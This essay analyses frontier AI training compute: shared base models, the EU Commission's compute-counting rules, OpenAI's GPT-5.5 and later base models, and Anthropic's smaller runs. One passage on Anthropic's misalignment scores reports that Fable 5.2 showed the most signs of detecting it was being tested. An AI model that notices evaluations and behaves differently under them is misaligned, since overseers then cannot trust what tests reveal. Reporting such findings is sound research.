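When several products share a base model, each one accounts for less of the pretraining cost. Kourabi and Patel say that OpenAI used GPT-4o as the base for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series. They present no evidence, but their claim is consistent with the tests suggesting that several of these models came from one pretraining run.

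If they are right, we could assign a quarter of the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to each of GPT-4o, o1, o3 and GPT-5. With the same hypothetical amount of RL as before, GPT-5's total would fall to 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and RL would make up 80 per cent of it. If we instead assigned all the shared compute to GPT-4o as the first model, RL would make up all of GPT-5's training compute. That would fairly describe the new compute OpenAI used for the final run, but it would leave out the pretraining needed to make such a model.

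Denain and Wu avoid this choice by counting a shared base model once and then adding the further training of each model built on it. This is the better method for studying budgets because it counts every run that led to a released model exactly once.

### The European Commission's rule

Regulators have had to settle some of these questions because the law can depend on the answer. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and it places extra duties on the model's developer. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain what to include in that total. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them, according to its *General FAQ*.

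The general principle is that a developer should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, with several exceptions.

| Use of compute | Does it count? |
|---|---|
| Pretraining, including that of a base model the developer reuses | Yes |
| Fine-tuning and other training that updates the model | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
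| Training a teacher model for distillation | No |
| Training a separate model to score answers | No |
| Exploratory experiments, including failed ones | No |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | No |

The computation used to generate discarded data also counts. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the computation for all 100, because it needed all of them to find the 10. By the same logic, the computation for a model's failed attempts during RL should count.

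In the example above, the Commission's rule would exclude the teacher's 2 × 10^26 FLOP of training but include the compute used to run it. At 2 FLOP per active parameter per token, a teacher with 830 billion active parameters would need about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP to write a trillion tokens. If OpenAI kept only one token in ten, it would have had to generate 10 trillion tokens to end up with a trillion, which would take 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP. GPT-5's total would then be 9.3 × 10^25 FLOP, close to the total if a tenth of the teacher's training compute were counted instead.

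The guidelines also treat a large pretraining run and everything the same developer later builds from it as one model. If GPT-5 shares GPT-4o's base, the two would be one model, and all the RL for o1, o3 and GPT-5 would count toward a single compute total. Models already on the European market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, and that deadline also covers their later versions. GPT-5 came out five days after the cutoff, so OpenAI's deadline for it could depend on whether it counts as the same model as GPT-4o. A company that modifies another developer's model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

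The rule works for identifying powerful models, but it leaves out the experiments that make up most of a research budget. It could still produce better figures than outsiders have, because a developer whose model crosses the threshold must send the European Commission an estimate, to two significant figures, that the developer judges to be accurate to within 30 per cent. Such estimates would considerably narrow the uncertainty about GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, but the Commission has promised to protect trade secrets in the information it collects.

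## Whether later models returned to larger pretraining

In 2026 OpenAI again released new base models, and they soon predicted text far better than GPT-4.5 did. It is less clear whether the company used more compute to pretrain them, because it published their losses without the matching compute figures. Anthropic also improved its base models that year, mostly with training runs smaller than GPT-4.5's, whose size is estimated from hardware.

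### Epoch AI's forecast for GPT-6

In September 2025, Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably take more training compute than GPT-4.5, based on both the growth of RL and the supply of chips. OpenAI expected to have many more chips by the end of the year, and Stargate Abilene, its large new data centre in Texas, was opening in phases. Companies had kept building data centres while the training runs for their best models grew slowly, so they had more computing power to spare for each run. Epoch AI thought growth in training compute could "come back with a vengeance", though perhaps not for long.

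A shortage of text or of RL tasks could still upset the forecast, and so could a dispute over what counts as training compute.

The forecast covers RL as well as pretraining, so it could come true without a return to larger pretraining. If GPT-6 took 8 × 10^25 FLOP for pretraining and the same for RL, its total of 1.6 × 10^26 would exceed the lowest hardware estimate for GPT-4.5, even with a smaller pretraining run.

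By 2026, OpenAI had enough chips for a bigger training run than GPT-4.5's. The highest hardware estimate for GPT-4.5 is 396 million H100-hours, or about 83 days on the equivalent of 200,000 H100s. By Epoch AI's estimates, that many chips equaled about half of OpenAI's stock at the end of 2024 and about a ninth of it a year later.

### Spud and the models that followed

GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, had a base model that was hardly better than GPT-4's at predicting text. Mowshowitz says base models began improving again with GPT-5.3. Kantrowitz confirmed in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman on GPT-5.5 “Spud,” AI Model Moats* (2026) that OpenAI released the model code-named Spud as GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026.

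Before the release, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told Kantrowitz that Spud was "a new pretrain" (*OpenAI President Greg Brockman*). He said it contained perhaps two years of research, and that he had spent most of the previous 18 months on the chips and software for big training runs. Two years before Spud, OpenAI was about to release GPT-4o, and six months after that point it was introducing its first reasoning models. So if Brockman's account is right, OpenAI kept working on pretraining throughout the period when its products seemed to show that it had moved on to RL.

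According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026), the company designed GPT-5.5 for Nvidia's 72-chip racks, which had arrived too late for GPT-4.5, and used them to train and serve it. The post says that larger models are often slower to serve but that GPT-5.5 is as fast as GPT-5.4, which hints that GPT-5.5 is larger. It does not say whether the racks were in Abilene or how much compute the training took.

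GPT-5.5 launched at $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, compared with $1.25 and $10 for GPT-5 and $75 and $150 for GPT-4.5. These prices are only weak evidence that GPT-5.5 is between the other two in size, because newer chips lower the cost of serving a model of any size.

Its base model predicted OpenAI's test code about as well as GPT-4.5's did. The big improvement came afterwards. Loss fell from 0.876 for GPT-4.5 to 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 and 0.732 for an unreleased model, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article by the Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心. gw estimates that five or six months passed between Spud and the pretraining behind GPT-6.2 Astra. By outside estimates, the largest training runs take three to four months, so OpenAI had time for at least one more big run after Spud, and perhaps several that overlapped.

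Epoch AI's prediction can't be checked yet because it compares two numbers that OpenAI has kept secret. It is probably right, given how many more chips OpenAI had and how much better its base models became. But this argument is based on what OpenAI had the resources to do, and a similar argument led AI Futures Project to expect a GPT-5 with 50 times GPT-4's compute.

### Why OpenAI's pretraining improved

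There are four main explanations for the faster fall in loss that Cotra and Denain measured, and they have different implications for the contrast between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

If the cause was mostly more computation, the reallocation looks temporary. OpenAI would have scaled up RL while it was cheap and then gone back to larger pretraining runs. The new racks arrived at about the right time, which would also support the hardware explanation.

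But OpenAI's own losses suggest that more compute alone was not enough to produce GPT-6.2 Astra's improvement. GPT-4o had a loss of 0.904, so GPT-4.5 improved on it by 0.028. By the lowest hardware estimate, this took about three times GPT-4o's compute. Astra improved on GPT-4.5 by another 0.115, about four times as much. If each improvement of 0.028 required tripling the compute again, Astra would have needed about a hundred times GPT-4.5's compute, or more than 10^28 FLOP. That would have taken all the chips OpenAI had at the end of 2025 over seven months. The higher hardware estimates imply that Astra would have needed even more compute. Compute alone is a plausible explanation only if GPT-4.5 was as small as Epoch AI's estimate from the model's benchmark scores implies, in which case Astra would have needed about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

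Better methods could have made up much of the difference. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured how much pretraining methods improved between 2019 and 2025. They took a publicly known model design and a public collection of text from each year, trained small models on different combinations, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better model designs by a factor of 3.7. The two kinds of improvement were mostly independent, so together they cut the compute needed by a factor of about 44, or a little less than half each year.

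At that pace, OpenAI could have matched GPT-4.5's base model 18 months later with about 40 per cent of the compute. GPT-5.5 may therefore have been a smaller training run than GPT-4.5, unless OpenAI trained a small model on extra text to make it cheap to serve. But two years of progress at the public pace reduces the compute needed by a factor of only about 3.5, far short of a hundred. If better methods explain most of the fall in loss, OpenAI's must have improved much faster than the public ones.

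Later models may well have returned to larger pretraining. Patel and Han's largest experiments used 10^19 FLOP, about a ten-millionth of what GPT-4.5 probably took, and they warn that careful selection of text might help large models less. They think the main value of better model designs was to make very large runs possible. Some methods also help more as training runs grow. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, illustrates this with invented numbers in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026). A technique might save 10 per cent of the compute on a run of 10^20 FLOP but make a run of 10^25 FLOP four times as efficient. A company that discovered such a technique and then built a larger cluster could not tell how much of the gain came from the technique and how much from the cluster.

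Pachocki seems to credit research. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), overfeed.news' short summary of his essay, reports that he can imagine "a similar avalanche of fundamental pretraining advancements" as soon as 2027. If he is right about 2026, pretraining had not run out of improvements, contrary to the more pessimistic readings. But making a model bigger without other changes may no longer have improved it much. Sutskever's claim that the field was returning to an age of research fits this explanation well.

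The third explanation, which gw favours, is that OpenAI repaired its pretraining and could then apply its backlog of research and its spare computing power. This supports the view that the contrast in 2025 reflected trouble at OpenAI, and it fits Brockman's two years of research and Chen's account of rebuilding the company's pretraining in the second half of 2025. But the repair explains only part of the improvement. OpenAI already had a base model as good as GPT-5.5's when it released GPT-4.5, so most of the later fall in loss must have come from something new.

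Finally, AI may have sped up the research. OpenAI says that more than 85 per cent of its staff use its coding agent, Codex, every week, and that Codex wrote software that made GPT-5.5 generate tokens over 20 per cent faster. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, estimates that the extra research labour made AI progress about twice as fast, though he also credits some of the recent acceleration to RL. A twofold speed-up is much smaller than the change in OpenAI's loss. Much of the research behind Spud also dates from 2024 and early 2025, when AI agents were much weaker. AI help is more plausible as a cause of the improvement after Spud. If it was the main cause, we can infer little from the recovery about why OpenAI chose a smaller model for GPT-5, because the company did not have that help when it made the choice.

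The dates best fit an explanation in which OpenAI first caught up with its own earlier work, using research it had been doing all along, and then had the chips to train several better models in quick succession.

### Anthropic's smaller runs

Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and Kaplan wrote that these included some that advanced the frontier. According to 机器之心, Sam McCandlish added that many had taken far less. The lowest hardware estimate for GPT-4.5 is 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, so most of these models probably took less computation than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had finished pretraining in 2024.

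Anthropic's later models used newer base models. On Anthropic's test data, the loss fell from 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026 and 0.237 for Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model. Outsiders had expected such improvements to require larger models. In April 2026, Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?* placed Mythos and Spud in a new class of larger models that would show how much increasing model size could still improve performance. Mythos may still belong in that class, since Kaplan said only that "most" of the models stayed under 10^26.

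Kaplan argues that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capabilities. He thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 FLOP in a single run, even if it put no limit on the pace of its research. Compute would still matter a great deal for experiments, synthetic data and RL. This is another reason not to infer a company's priorities from the size of its final runs.

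Anthropic has a political interest in this disclosure. California's and New York's AI safety laws use a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, and since June 2026 the company has asked for a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for large developers. The wording is worth reading closely because of that interest, which is not a good reason to doubt the disclosure.

Kaplan's evidence about RL includes a comparison directly relevant to GPT-4.5. The capability scores below come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and each company's losses were measured on its own test data.

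| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

GPT-4.5 scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o, less than half of o3's gain. Anthropic also improved its product for a time without improving the base model. Its three Sonnet models had the same loss, but their scores rose by 10.5 points. Most of that gain came with 3.7, the first of the three trained to reason at length.

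Kaplan fears that a limit on loss would favour small base models with very intensive RL. OpenAI probably chose something close to this for GPT-5 without such a limit. Anthropic prefers strong base models, partly for safety. It put four models of different sizes through post-training at about the same time and scored them for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better. The scores fell from 3.19 for the smallest, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this preliminary because Fable 5.2 also showed the most signs of detecting that it was being tested. If the pattern holds, it gives companies a reason to invest in pretraining even when RL is the cheaper way to raise a benchmark score.

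### The rest of the industry

Reasoning training spread to every leading developer, though nostalgebraist's comparison suggests it may have produced gains at Anthropic about a year later than at OpenAI.

By September 2026 researchers outside the largest companies also treated RL as standard. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed three of them in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026). Charlie O'Neill, head of model training at Baseten, described a transformer (the usual type of language model) plus RL as "basically the current recipe". Beren Millidge, whose company Zyphra develops open models, said that RL already produces some ability beyond the tasks used in training. When Patel asked what could hold AI back, Millidge answered that models might excel at the tasks in their training environments and still fall short in the real world. John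 Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, agreed and added that models' weakest abilities tend to hold them back. Both concerns are reasons for developers to want broad abilities from pretraining as well as practice on particular tasks.

None of this shows that other companies cut pretraining to free up compute for RL. The available information about Grok 4 and SemiAnalysis's low estimates of post-training at Qwen and Google suggest that they did not, at least for models released in 2025.

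RL can even justify spending more on pretraining. The Chinchilla study found that, for a fixed amount of training compute, about 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss. Patel and Han say that leading models now use up to a hundred times that ratio, because a small model trained on more data is cheaper to run, both for customers and during RL. A model with 50 billion active parameters would take 3 × 10^23 FLOP to pretrain at the Chinchilla ratio and 3 × 10^25 at a hundred times that ratio. A company that plans to generate billions of attempts with a model during RL can therefore have good reason to pretrain it for far longer, while still choosing a model much smaller than GPT-4.5.

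The companies shared some of OpenAI's reasons for turning to RL. In early 2025, RL was a cheap way to improve a model, and none of them wanted to fall behind at coding. But they did not all have OpenAI's reported trouble with pretraining. They also did not all share its difficulty in running very large models, since Google and Anthropic had other chips.

The later models are still trained with RL. Brockman described RL as the stage that follows a new base model, and said OpenAI would do "much more of each of these steps". Raschka also expects the big companies to keep investing in pretraining. In 2026, OpenAI stopped building its flagship products on a base model little better than GPT-4's, and Anthropic's base models improved over the same period. Neither company has shown that these changes required a return to ever larger pretraining runs.
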